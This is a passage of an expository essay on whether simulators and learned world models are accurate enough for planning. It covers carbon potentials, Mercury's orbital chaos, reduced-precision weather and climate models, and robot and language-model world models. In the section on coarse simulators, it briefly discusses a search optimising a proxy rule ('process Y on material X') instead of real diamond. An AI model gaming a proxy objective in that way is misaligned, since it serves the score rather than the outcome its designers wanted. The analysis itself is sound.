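| ORB-v3 | 15% | 14% | 2 |
| MACE-OMAT-0 | 24% | 26% | 17 |
| MACE-MP-0b3 | 29% | 33% | 10 |

Force error separates the two reliable potentials from the two unreliable ones, but it ranks the unreliable two in the wrong order. It also doesn't predict the densities at which a potential will fail. MACE-MP-0b3 has similar force errors for graphite-like and diamond-like carbon, but it finished every run up to 2.5 grams per cubic centimetre and failed every run at 3.0 and 3.5, where more of the atoms form four bonds, as in diamond.

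Three of these potentials shared a training dataset, and all three produced too few six-membered rings of atoms in pure carbon, even though two of them have quite different designs. Agreement between models trained on the same data is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

Other recent work supports the usual scores more strongly. *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction* (2025) found that a lower energy error predicted better vibrational properties more reliably among potentials that conserve energy than among those that don't. *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (2026) found that errors in thermal conductivity fell steadily as training data increased, with no sign of a threshold. Thermal conductivity depends on how the energy changes as atoms move away from their resting positions, so a potential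 can give accurate energies for crystals at rest and still get the conductivity wrong.

Even closely related potentials can be good enough for one macroscopic property and poor for another. *ILMlip* (2026) reports melting points for seven metals and salts that are off by 58 kelvin on average, but densities for molten alkali chlorides that are 11 to 18% too low. Density is as macroscopic as any fact in Soto's argument, so a modeller can't assume that a fact will be easy to get right just because it is macroscopic.

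### How a coarse simulator would recognise diamond

All these potentials track individual atoms, but Soto allowed that his simulator might represent nothing smaller than molecules, and perhaps only larger pieces of matter. Yudkowsky's definition of diamond depends on the bonds between carbon atoms, so it can't be applied to a simulator that represents neither atoms nor bonds.

A kilogram of carbon at room temperature and atmospheric pressure can be diamond or graphite, depending on its history, so composition, temperature and pressure don't determine which it is. The simulator would have to store another property of each piece of carbon, such as its density, which is about 3.5 grams per cubic centimetre for diamond and 2.3 for graphite. It would also need rules for when one form changes into the other.

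Soto hoped that physicists would solve the problem by finding a framework that covers both atoms and large objects. He suggested two alternatives in case they didn't.

One was a hybrid simulator that would switch to a rough atomic model wherever the coarse model showed a high enough concentration of carbon, then check whether the material was diamond. Soto called this highly speculative and possibly unworkable. One difficulty is that the coarse model doesn't contain atomic positions, so the atomic model would have to reconstruct them from the way the carbon formed. That is fairly easy for a single crystal that grew slowly, but carbon that cooled quickly can be a disordered mixture of atoms with three bonds and atoms with four. For such carbon, the diamond count would depend on the kind of simulation in which several of the potentials above failed.

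He also suggested giving the simulator rules about large-scale properties and processes. One rule might be that graphite becomes diamond if a machine holds it with molten iron at a certain temperature and pressure. Rules like this can come straight from experiments, so they avoid the errors of DFT. But they cover only the processes their writers know. A list written in 1955 would have included high-pressure presses but probably not growth from hot gas, which became practical only in the 1980s. A search that used the list would have given no credit to a machine that made diamond from gas.

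A rule can also make the simulator count diamond that isn't there. If the rule omits an important condition, such as keeping oxygen away from the hot carbon, the simulator will count diamond in a chamber where the carbon has burned. Soto thought that physicists could make the rules strict enough to prevent this, though the rules would then miss some real diamond. That seems the better error, because missing real diamond only makes the search undervalue some good designs, while counting false diamond could make it choose a worthless one.

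Soto thought the score would very likely track real diamond. But he admitted in a footnote that the rules might produce a machine that maximises "process Y on material X" instead of diamond, even if the two usually coincide. Such a machine might keep putting material X through process Y even when another process would make twice as much diamond.

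## Physics and planetary facts: orbits and weather

Errors in simulated planetary orbits and weather grow with time, even if the model's laws are exact, whereas an error in the calculated energy of a diamond stays the same size however long the diamond lasts. Soto's simulator would have to cover billions of years of orbits and weather, so its accuracy over the first few steps is a poor guide to its accuracy later.

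### Chaos and the Lyapunov time

A system is chaotic if small differences between two of its states grow exponentially, on average, until they are about as large as the system allows. After a time t, an error that started at size δ₀ has grown to roughly

δ₀·e^(t/τ)

The Lyapunov time, τ, is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of e, which is about 2.7. If a prediction becomes useless when its error reaches Δ, it lasts for about

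T = τ·ln(Δ/δ₀)

Because of the logarithm, better measurements extend a prediction only a little. For the inner planets, τ is about 5 million years. If astronomers knew Mercury's position to within a centimetre, which is far better than they do, the error would still grow to the size of Mercury's orbit in about 150 million years. Knowing the position a thousand times better would add only 35 million years. Abbot, Webber and colleagues found a similar timescale in their simulations for *Rare Event Sampling Improves Mercury Instability Statistics* (2021), where orbits that started almost identically spread apart after 100 to 150 million years.

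A simulation that starts at the birth of the Solar System must run for about 900 Lyapunov times to reach the present. To put the planets where they are today, it would need about 400 more digits in its starting state than in its answer, and ordinary computer arithmetic carries 16. Soto's imagined computer could try every 400-digit starting state and keep those that match the sensor readings. But after the last reading, the matching simulations would diverge again, in their weather within weeks and in their planets' positions after a hundred million years or so.

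This matters less if the simulator only has to predict statistics (how often each kind of state occurs) rather than a trajectory (the system's state at a particular time). *Climate Modelling in Low-Precision* (Paxton, Chantry and colleagues, 2021) uses this distinction to separate climate modelling from weather forecasting. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Paris on 1 June 2060, but a climate model can estimate how often it rains there in June.

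A planner that compares average scores needs only the statistics of outcomes, as in the example of the diamond factory that depends on one radioactive atom. Chaos alone therefore doesn't defeat Soto's argument, but small errors in the model's laws can change those statistics a lot.

### Mercury's orbit over five billion years

Astronomers want to know whether the planets will keep their orbits for the next five billion years or so, while the Sun goes on shining much as it does now. Mercury is the most likely to lose its orbit. Its orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, and Jupiter's ellipse turns a little more slowly. If the two ever turn at the same rate, Jupiter's small pulls on Mercury add up instead of cancelling, and Mercury's ellipse becomes more and more elongated until the planet hits Venus or falls into the Sun.

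Jacques Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau simulated the future of the Solar System 2,501 times for a 2009 paper in *Nature*, using starting positions that all agreed with the measurements. In about 1% of the runs, Mercury's orbit became elongated enough for a collision. In one run, the disturbance spread to the other inner planets after about 3.3 billion years, and a collision with the Earth became possible. From these simulations, Abbot and colleagues calculate a 0.8% probability of instability, give or take 0.18%.

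Those runs included general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. When Laskar and Gastineau left it out of a smaller set of runs, Mercury's orbit became unstable in about 60% of them.

Relativity changes the Sun's pull on Mercury by only about one part in ten million. This turns Mercury's elliptical orbit by an extra 0.43 arcseconds per year (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), a rate at which one full turn would take three million years. But Mercury's ellipse turns at about 5.6 arcseconds per year in total and Jupiter's at about 4.3, and the difference that protects Mercury is only about 1.3. Without relativity it would be about 0.9, and the slow chaotic changes in the orbits would close the gap much more often.

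In *Simple physics and integrators accurately reproduce Mercury instability statistics* (2022), Abbot, Hernandez and colleagues investigated which other refinements matter. They ran two new ensembles (sets of runs from slightly different starting states) of 2,750 runs each and compared them with three earlier ones, including one by Richard Zeebe from 2015. All five included some version of relativity.

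| Ensemble | Runs | Included besides the Sun and eight planets | Time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laskar and Gastineau, 2009 | 2,501 | Pluto, the Moon, tides, the Sun's flattening | 9.13 days, effectively about 5.3 |
| Zeebe, 2015 | 1,600 | Pluto | 4 days |
| Abbot and colleagues, 2021 | 1,008 | nothing | 8.06 days |
| Abbot and colleagues, 2022, fixed step | 2,750 | nothing | 3.16 days |
| Abbot and colleagues, 2022, variable step | 2,750 | nothing | shorter as the orbit elongates |

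Four of the five ensembles, all but the one from 2021, had statistically indistinguishable instability rates. So the Moon, Pluto, the tides and the slight bulge at the Sun's equator made no detectable difference. Relativity was necessary, but a crude approximation was enough, with one extra term in the Sun's gravity that depends only on distance. Across the four ensembles' 9,601 runs, the probability that Mercury has become unstable roughly triples with each further billion years and reaches about 0.9% after five billion.

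Finding no detectable difference does not rule out a modest one. So few runs became unstable that two ensembles of this size would look different only if their true probabilities of instability were as far apart as, say, 0.8% and 1.3%.

The 2021 ensemble had significantly more instabilities than most of the others at some point between 3.75 and 4.75 billion years. Abbot and colleagues suspect that its time step was the cause. Mercury orbits the Sun in 88 days and moves fastest at its closest approach, so eight-day steps can track that part of an elongated orbit poorly and introduce artificial chaos. The evidence for this is modest, because the test compared several ensembles at many times and never found a significant difference between the 2021 ensemble and the variable-step one.

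A simulation can correctly predict whether Mercury meets Venus even if it gets the details of the encounter wrong. By the time Mercury can meet Venus, a strict rule calls for a time step of 0.23 days, but a fixed step of 3.16 days gave the same statistics. The outcome is usually settled by then, because most orbits that stay moderately elongated for long eventually become unstable.

Suppose a planner could build a factory on Mercury that makes 100 tonnes of diamond if Mercury's orbit lasts five billion years and none otherwise, or a factory elsewhere that always makes 70 tonnes. A model that includes relativity predicts an average of about 99 tonnes from the Mercury factory, so the planner should build there. A model with only Newton's gravity predicts about 40 tonnes, which would lead the planner to choose the wrong site. Leaving the Moon out of the model would not change the choice.

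Not every tiny effect can be decisive, so a threshold can still be safe. Relativity is tiny compared with the Sun's pull, but it increases the gap between the two turning rates by almost half, and that gap determines Mercury's fate. The Sun's flattening also turns Mercury's ellipse, but at less than a thousandth of the rate that relativity does, so there is no reason to expect it to matter. A physicist who knows the mechanism can sort the effects in advance by comparing each with the gap. Someone who doesn't know the mechanism has to run thousands of simulations, switching off one effect at a time, and can only test effects that somebody has thought of.

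### Fewer digits in weather models

Modelers can change the precision of a weather model's arithmetic without changing its physics. Computers usually store a number in 64, 32 or 16 bits, which gives about 16, 7 or 3 significant digits. For decades most weather models used 64 bits. Váňa, Carver and colleagues remark in *Single-precision IFS* that 16 digits might seem excessive for a temperature when even the third digit is significantly uncertain.

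Researchers compared 32-bit arithmetic with the usual 64-bit arithmetic in the forecast model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They made 46 ensemble forecasts at each precision, with starting dates spread over a year. Each ensemble had 50 runs, and the grid spacing was about 50 kilometres. The 32-bit forecasts were almost as good as the 64-bit ones and needed about 40% less computing.

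The 32-bit forecasts were better in one respect. The model gains or loses a little air as it runs, which shifts its temperatures in the tropics, and in the 32-bit version this shift happened to offset an existing bias there. The advantage disappeared when the researchers corrected the mass of air in both versions, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the scores alone that the rounding itself improved the forecasts.

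Daily forecasts took several more years to change. In 2018, Düben, Diamantakis and colleagues reported in *Progress in using single precision in the IFS* that 32-bit runs still conserved the total mass of air less well than 64-bit runs, so they needed a correction, and that some ensemble scores were still worse. A few sensitive calculations had to stay at 64 bits, as did much of data assimilation, which combines observations with an earlier forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere.

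ECMWF switched its forecasts to 32 bits in May 2021 and used the computing time this saved to increase the vertical levels in its ensembles from 91 to 137. Rodwell, Diamantakis and colleagues report in *IFS upgrade provides more skilful ensemble forecasts* that the switch itself made almost no difference to the single high-resolution forecast. The extra levels improved many ensemble scores by 0.5 to 2%, and scores for temperature in the stratosphere by 5 to 20%, but temperature scores near the ground got up to 1% worse by day 14. Rounding errors had been small compared with the errors from coarse vertical levels, so using fewer digits and more levels made most forecasts more accurate.

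How many digits are worth carrying depends on how well anyone knows the starting state. In his lecture slides for ECMWF, Hatfield (2024), in *Reduced-precision computing for Earth-system modelling*, demonstrates this with three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a much simplified model of convection:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The demonstration runs the equations at different precisions, from both an exact and a slightly wrong starting state, and compares the results with a 64-bit run treated as the truth. The expected results can be calculated from the formula for T, using a Lyapunov time of about 1.1 time units, a solution range of about 50 units, and the initial error. Rounding a typical value of 20 introduces an error of at most 0.01 at 16 bits and about a millionth at 32 bits. The table gives the time until the error is as large as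 the solutions' whole range.

| Error in the starting state | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 19 | 41 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

These figures are rough because they treat rounding as a single error at the start, when it happens at every step. Each increase in precision doubles how long a prediction stays useful if the starting state is exact, but the extra digits add nothing if the starting state is off by 0.1, or about half a percent.

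Fewer digits are also useful as a forecast goes on. *The Relationship between Numerical Precision and Forecast Lead Time in the Lorenz’95 System* reports that the number of bits needed falls linearly with time in another simple chaotic model. Each time the forecast error doubles, one more bit at the end of every number becomes meaningless.

### Where 16 bits are too few

Using 16-bit numbers in weather models has caused problems that the size of the forecast error doesn't predict. The standard 16-bit format can't represent a number above 65,504, and air pressure at sea level is about 101,000 pascals. Hatfield, Düben and colleagues (2020), in *Mixed-Precision Arithmetic in Earth-System Modelling*, avoided this problem in one computationally intensive part of ECMWF's model by rescaling the numbers first. They also had to keep the calculations for the largest weather patterns at 64 bits. With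 both precautions, the forecasts remained accurate.

Learned weather models behave similarly. In *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models*, Siegert (2026) ran five models from 52 starting dates. When he converted only the neural networks to 16 bits, the typical global error changed by at most 1.4%, and by about 0.5% or less in four of the five. Forecasts became 1.3 to 3.5 times faster. But the temperatures, pressures and winds passed from one step to the next had to stay at 32 bits. The pressures overflow in the standard 16-bit format, and a format with a wider range but fewer digits rounds them by about 150 pascals.

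Slow processes can also fail in a simulation because each step's change is small enough to be rounded away. Paxton and colleagues simulated a column of soil 60 metres deep that starts at 273 kelvin while its surface is held at 280. Heat should spread downwards over the years. In the first half-hour step, the layer below the surface should warm by about 0.009 kelvin. But near 273 kelvin, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are a quarter of a kelvin apart, so the computer rounds the new temperature back to the old one. This happens at every step, so the soil never warms. With 32 bits, heat spreads into the soil but stops once the changes per step fall below about 0.000015 kelvin.

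The model must store soil temperatures to within a hundred-thousandth of a degree, which is far more precise than anyone needs the final answer to be. It adds up a very large number of tiny changes, and rounding to fewer digits would remove all of them in the same direction. A modeller who chose the precision based on the accuracy wanted in the final answer would therefore use far too few bits. Paxton and colleagues solve the problem by rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct. Longer time steps would also help.

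Rounding can distort long-run statistics as well as trajectories. At 16 bits, Lorenz's 1963 equations have so few possible states that the solution soon falls into a repeating loop, the kind of false cycle Soto worried about in his own simulator. Random rounding also prevents this. At 32 bits, the long-run statistics were as close to those of the 64-bit runs as the 64-bit runs were to each other. For a simple model of the global atmosphere, about 12 bits for the significant digits were enough, compared with 52 in a 64-bit number.

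A changing climate is a harder test of reduced precision. *Climate Change Modelling at Reduced Float Precision with Stochastic Rounding* (2022) describes a simulation of a warming world in which reducing precision to the 16-bit level shifted the global surface temperature by about 0.09 kelvin over the first ten years. Restoring 64 bits for only one step, the interpolation of sea and land data, cut the error to about 0.03 kelvin. The improvement did not last through the later years, so rounding elsewhere must also matter.

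### How far ahead anyone can forecast the weather

In an ordinary chaotic system, better measurements always let us predict further ahead. Each thousandfold improvement, for example, lets us predict Mercury's position another 35 million years ahead. In 1969, however, Lorenz argued that weather forecasts may have a time limit that no improvement in the measurements can extend.

His reason was that air moves in eddies of every size, from gusts to storm systems thousands of kilometres across, and that small eddies change faster than large ones. An error in the smallest eddies soon spoils eddies twice their size, and these spoil eddies twice as large again. In ordinary turbulence, the time for each stage is proportional to the size of the eddy raised to the power 2/3, so each stage takes only 63% as long as the one for eddies twice as large. Suppose the last stage, which spoils the largest weather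 systems, takes 5 days. The forecast then lasts for

5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + 1.25 + … days

with one more term each time instruments can see eddies half as large. The terms shrink so fast that the sum never exceeds 13.5 days. Soon each new term is worth hours and then minutes. Only a perfect starting state would escape the limit, and one misplaced gust is enough to bring it back.

The 5 days are only an example, and the result depends on small eddies having enough energy. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace the familiar two-week limit to a different source, a 1966 report in which errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. They also cite recent criticism that Lorenz's 1969 model left out important processes and can't give a numerical limit for the real atmosphere. More complete models give somewhat longer limits. One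 study they cite found that cutting starting errors to a tenth of today's would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Others put the limit at about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

Vonich and Hakim then used hindsight to try to exceed these limits. They used GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind trained on decades of past weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they made a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, and repeated the process many times. The tuned starting states cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. When they tuned a subset over 32 days, the forecasts kept some skill for about 33 days.

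With 32-bit numbers, tuning the starting state stopped being worthwhile beyond 14 days, and the longer runs needed 64 bits. This fits the table for Lorenz's equations. Extra digits help when the starting state is almost perfect for the model, as it is after tuning.

These starting states are less likely to describe the real atmosphere well. When Vonich and Hakim gave them to another learned model, Pangu-Weather, its errors fell by at most 21%, on day four. Much of the tuning must therefore have compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes. A follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), left the starting states alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, with similar gains. Vonich and Hakim then tuned both together but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The gap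 between the two models' average improvements fell from 64% to 10%, which suggests that the remaining changes came closer to correcting real errors in the measured state.

These results don't refute Lorenz, because GraphCast's grid points in these experiments were one degree apart, about 110 kilometres at the equator, and the model therefore contains none of the small eddies that his argument depends on. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig tested whether a learned model, Pangu-Weather, reproduces the butterfly effect by starting it with very small errors. The errors grew more slowly than they do in a detailed physical simulation. A model with that defect would make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Vonich and Hakim's result shows that a month-long forecast is possible inside GraphCast when the weather for that month is already known.

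Learned models have also done worse than their average scores suggest on events more extreme than any in their training data. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that ECMWF's physics-based model forecast record heat, cold and wind better than several learned models did. The learned models tended to predict less extreme values than occurred, and their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the record.

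In another 2025 study, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all the strong tropical cyclones from a learned model's training data and then tested it on the strongest category. The model forecast storms that were too weak, so it could not extrapolate to strengths missing from its training data. It did better when the training data included strong cyclones from a different ocean, so it could apply what it had learned in one region to another.

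### Simple and complex climate models

The Earth's average surface temperature is the kind of macroscopic fact Soto had in mind. To a first approximation, it depends on how much sunlight the planet absorbs and how much heat it radiates to space, so a model needs very little detail to predict how the temperature will change. Some models from the 1970s consisted of a few equations for this balance.

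In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with the observations. Projections depend on guesses about future emissions as well as on the model's physics. When the researchers corrected for the difference between the assumed and actual changes in greenhouse gases and other influences, 14 of the 17 were consistent. James Hansen's 1988 projection, for example, overestimated the warming by about 50%, mainly because he assumed methane and chlorofluorocarbon levels that were too high.

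In 2023 Geoffrey Supran and colleagues reached a similar result when they evaluated projections that ExxonMobil scientists had made or reported between 1977 and 2003. They judged 63 to 83% of the projections accurate.

Climate models have since become much more detailed, but the added detail alone has done little to narrow the main uncertainty, which is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 1979 a committee under Jule Charney put it between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, and in 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) still gave the same likely range. The models the IPCC used then gave values from 2.1 to 4.7 °C, and the next, more complex generation gave values from 1.8 to 5.6 °C.

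The IPCC narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity in 2021, to between 2.5 and 4 °C. It relied mainly on evidence such as the warming measured so far, climates of the distant past and studies of individual processes like cloud formation, and no longer took the range directly from the spread of the models. Clouds are the main reason for that spread. They form at scales far smaller than a global model's grid, and modellers who represent them in more detail have more choices to make, which can make their models' results differ more.

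A few equations were enough to get global warming about right, and thousands more have not precisely determined the number those equations depend on most. The extra detail helps with other questions. A model with a single temperature for the whole planet can't predict how rainfall will change in one river valley, which an engineer needs to know to choose the height of a dam there.

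## Prediction error and task success in learned world models

No convenient equations describe how a crumpled towel moves when a robot hand pushes it, so robotics teams often train a neural network to predict the motion from recordings. Teams often choose which network to keep by its prediction error, which is quick to measure, because testing how well a robot plans with each network takes many trials. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026 that measured both, lower prediction error did not always lead to more task success.

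### Trained on single steps, used for long plans

LeWorldModel, which Maes and colleagues released in 2026, is a small learned world model. An encoder turns each camera image into 192 numbers, called an embedding. A predictor takes the embeddings of the last few images, together with an action, and estimates the embedding of the next image. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between this estimate and the embedding of the image that actually came next in a recording. An extra term in the training loss stops the encoder from giving every image the same embedding, which would bring the prediction error to zero but leave the model useless.

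The planner starts with an image of the goal. It samples 300 sequences of actions, runs each through the predictor, and keeps the 30 whose predicted end states are closest to the goal's embedding. It then samples 300 new sequences similar to those 30 and repeats the process. The agent carries out the best sequence, takes a new image and plans again.

Planning uses the predictor under harder conditions than training does. In training, every prediction starts from real images, but in a rollout only the first one does. The planner also tries actions that don't appear in the training recordings. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between predicting what usually happens and predicting what would happen if the agent acted differently. Suppose a network learns from recordings of a driver who always brakes at red lights.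 It can predict that the car will stop at the next red light without learning what the brake pedal does. A planner using this network could then wrongly predict that the car will stop even if nobody brakes.

In 2020 Nathan Lambert and colleagues named this problem objective mismatch. Engineers train the model to predict well but want it for control. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (Cheung and He, 2026) recounts Lambert and colleagues' finding that better one-step prediction does not reliably come with better control. One response is Grimm and colleagues' value equivalence, which ignores errors that don't affect the value of any plan. Yu and colleagues argue that researchers who build world models from video generators have since run into the same problem without using the earlier remedies.

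### Less error, same success

Cheung and He tested whether reducing a network's one-step error would make it better for planning. They took LeWorldModel networks that Maes and colleagues had trained and trained them for five more passes through the training data, repeating this with three different random seeds. To express the error in physical terms, they trained a separate decoder to read positions and angles from the embeddings, and applied it to both real and predicted embeddings.

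PushT is a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a given position. Cheung and He saved a copy of the network after each epoch and tested each copy on 50 problems, with three random seeds for the planner. The last column of the table covers only problems in which the block starts in an area with few recordings.

| Extra epochs | Change in one-step error | Success, all problems | Success, few recordings |
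|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | −32.0% | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| 2 | −36.8% | 93.6% | 85.8% |
| 3 | −37.9% | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| 4 | −39.3% | 94.7% | 88.3% |
| 5 | −39.7% | 94.7% | 87.5% |

The first epoch cut the error by 32% and raised success by 4.4 percentage points. After that the error kept falling in all three training runs, but success stayed about the same. Across the fifteen copies saved after epochs 1 to 5, the correlation between error and success was −0.010. Including the original network changes the correlation to −0.88, entirely because of the improvement in the first epoch.

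Success may have stopped rising because it was already so high that it had little room to improve. Cheung and He checked this with the problems in the last column, where the original network failed a fifth of the time. Success on these problems also rose after the first epoch and then stopped. In another test, they raised the share of training examples that came from such places from 27% to 44%, and again found no detectable improvement in planning.

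The PushT results are weaker evidence for a threshold than the correlation suggests, because they can't distinguish a true threshold from slow improvement. Between the first and fifth epochs, the error fell by only another 11%. If the failure rate had fallen in proportion, it would have gone from 5.6% to 4.9%. Cheung and He say that with 50 problems they can't detect effects smaller than about 4 to 7 points, so they would have missed this 0.7-point drop. Even where recordings were scarce, a proportional improvement would have been only about one point, which is also too small to detect.

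TwoRoom, a task in which the agent is a dot that has to reach a goal in one of two rooms joined by a door, provides stronger evidence. Five more epochs of training cut the one-step error by 93%, but success changed by −0.7 percentage points (95% interval −4.2 to +3.1). The original network had failed about 15% of the time, so success would have risen by about 14 points if failures had fallen in proportion to the error. Something other than one-step error must have caused most of the failures.

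Cheung and He didn't test what that other cause was. They suggest that errors might build up during rollouts, the planner's search might be too weak, or the average error might mostly reflect situations that plans never reach. They also tested only one small network design, with about 15 million parameters, in three simple simulated tasks.

In the third task, a robot arm moves a cube. The same network succeeded between 58% and 84% of the time, depending only on the planner's random seed. A team that ran each version of its model once could therefore report a gain of 26 percentage points from a change that had no effect.

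### More accurate models that overshoot

An independent reproduction of LeWorldModel found a case where the less accurate model planned better. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) compared the network that Maes and colleagues released for TwoRoom with two he trained himself. His first network was much less accurate, partly because a mistake in preparing the data left out four of every five actions. He later corrected the mistake and trained a second, more accurate network.

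Singh took each goal position from later in a recording, either 25 frames after the start ("near" in the table) or 100 frames after it ("far"). The one-step error is relative to that of predicting no movement, and lower is better. The arena is roughly 192 units across.

| Network | One-step error | Near goals reached | Far goals reached in 50 steps | Far goals reached in 150 steps | Average final distance from far goal after at most 50 steps |
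|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's first | 0.83 | 78% | 54% | 80% | 40.5 |
| Released | 0.41 | 84% | 12% | 14% | 122.5 |
| Singh's corrected | 0.12 | 94% | 20% | 26% | 116.6 |
| None (random actions) | – | 18% | 0% | 2% | 111.1 |

For near goals, more accurate networks did better, although with 50 trials each the differences could be due to chance. For far goals, the least accurate network did best by a wide margin. With the two more accurate networks, the agent reached the goal more often than an agent taking random actions, but ended up farther from it on average.

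Singh found that the agent tended to travel too far. Tripling the number of steps barely helped the two accurate networks but raised the least accurate one's success rate by 26 points. He suggests that an accurate model may make the differences between plans look sharper, so the planner picks more extreme actions, but he didn't test this.

The planner's scoring may also be part of the problem. Each plan covers only 25 steps, which is usually enough to reach a near goal but often not a far one. For a far goal, the planner has to choose the plan whose last embedding is closest to the goal's, and that plan may not lead towards the door even if the model's predictions are accurate.

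Singh's comparison can't show that accuracy itself made planning worse. The least accurate network used one previous image and the other two used three, so the number of images could explain the difference. He also trained each network only once. The far goals are unusual too, because only recordings that reached the time limit were long enough to supply them.

The released network's success depended heavily on the choice of goals. It reached 84% of near goals, but from the same 50 starting points it reached only 8% of the targets pursued in the original recordings, even though Singh allowed three times as many steps.

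### Language models that predict what happens next

Some agents work entirely in text, and a language model can serve as their simulator. Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your World Model*, tested this with household chores, text adventures, an online shop, negotiations and a word game about spotting an impostor. At each turn, the agent proposed five actions, and the world model predicted in writing what each would lead to. The agent rated each predicted result from 1 to 10 and took the highest-rated action.

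The researchers compared four ways to make a world model from a language model: giving it only instructions, adding five random examples of past actions and results, adding the five most similar examples from a store of past experience, and fine-tuning it (training it further) on that experience. They tried each method on all 20 combinations of four language models and five settings.

Fidelity was a rating from 1 to 10, given by another language model, of how well each prediction matched what really happened. Utility was the agent's total reward divided by the reward it earned when the real environment supplied the predictions, so a utility of 1 means the world model was as useful as a perfect one.

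Ashok and colleagues conclude that fidelity is only loosely related to reward and can rank the methods differently. In the text adventures, for example, retrieving similar examples gave slightly higher average fidelity than fine-tuning but slightly lower utility. Most of these disagreements are small. In 13 of the 20 combinations, the method with the highest fidelity also had the highest utility, and in one more it tied for highest. In the other six, choosing by fidelity would have lost at most 0.08 in utility. Choosing by fidelity mainly failed when the methods had similar utility, as one would expect when errors are only slightly larger than the decision margin.

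Fidelity was a worse guide to whether an agent should use a world model at all. In the text adventures, Llama 8B had a utility of 0 without a world model and 0.16 with one whose fidelity was 3.4. Gemma 31B, a much stronger agent, fell from 0.85 to 0.76 when it used a world model whose fidelity was 5.2. Gemma already made good choices that wrong predictions could spoil, whereas Llama had no utility to lose. A better agent may therefore need a more accurate world model to benefit from one.

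### Convincing videos and useful ones

Many recent world models take a camera image and a planned action and generate video of what the camera would record next. People often judge these models by how realistic the video looks. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead tested how much they help an agent in four kinds of simulated task. The agent had to identify a partly hidden object, find the place that matched a photograph, answer questions about a building, or move objects with a robot arm. It proposed several plans, compared the videos of their predicted results, acted on the best plan and repeated the process.

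A world model often helped. In the object task, one agent's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 64.8% with the best commercial video generator. But better-looking videos didn't reliably lead to more success. Controllability, or how closely the video follows the planned action, mattered more. For example, an agent deciding whether to turn towards the bedroom can't use a video of the kitchen, however good it looks.

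Bigger generators didn't reliably help either. Generators with 13 billion and 1.5 billion parameters gave the same accuracy in the object task, 57.7%. In the photograph task, success was slightly higher with the smaller one, 40.3% against 36.1%, a difference of only six attempts out of 144. Training a generator further on recordings of actions and their results helped more than switching to a stronger generator. In the photograph task, a simple rule-based agent's success rate rose from 2% without a world model to 21% with a 1.5-billion-parameter generator trained this way and 23% with a 14-billion-parameter one.

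*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between visual quality and usefulness in 14 models for two-armed robots. But a realistic video isn't necessarily accurate. It can be sharp and steady yet show the wrong outcome, while a blurry video of the right outcome may be good enough for choosing a plan. These results are therefore a reason not to judge accuracy by appearance, but they don't show that accuracy is unimportant.

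### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model that predicts well can also fail when used for a different purpose. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 10 million simulated sequences of planet positions, each from a different solar system. The network could then predict orbits in new solar systems, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

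The simulated planets obeyed Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G·m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned anything like this law. They trained it further to output the force on each planet, using a limited number of examples. If its way of predicting orbits already involved forces, it should have learned this quickly.

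The model's force predictions were poor. For each of five samples of solar systems, the researchers used a program to search for a simple formula that matched the predictions. It found a different formula each time, and none was Newton's law. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered the correct law from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

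Part of the failure may have been unavoidable. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, so it is hard to infer the planet's mass from its recorded positions, even though the force depends on that mass. This can't explain everything, because three of the five formulas left out the distance, which is easy to calculate from the positions.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello, a board game in which players place pieces on a grid. They took a network that predicted legal moves and trained it further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had pieces in the wrong places but still had the correct set of legal next moves. The network had learned enough about the board for its original task. Networks that tracked the board more accurately also did better when trained for new tasks, such as deciding which player had more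 pieces.

This matters when the objective changes after training. To predict undisturbed orbits, it is enough to know that planets follow ellipses, which Johannes Kepler found before Newton explained why. But if a spacecraft fires its engine halfway round, it leaves its old ellipse, and an engineer needs to know how forces change motion to predict where it will go. A model's low error on undisturbed orbits doesn't show whether it can make this prediction correctly.

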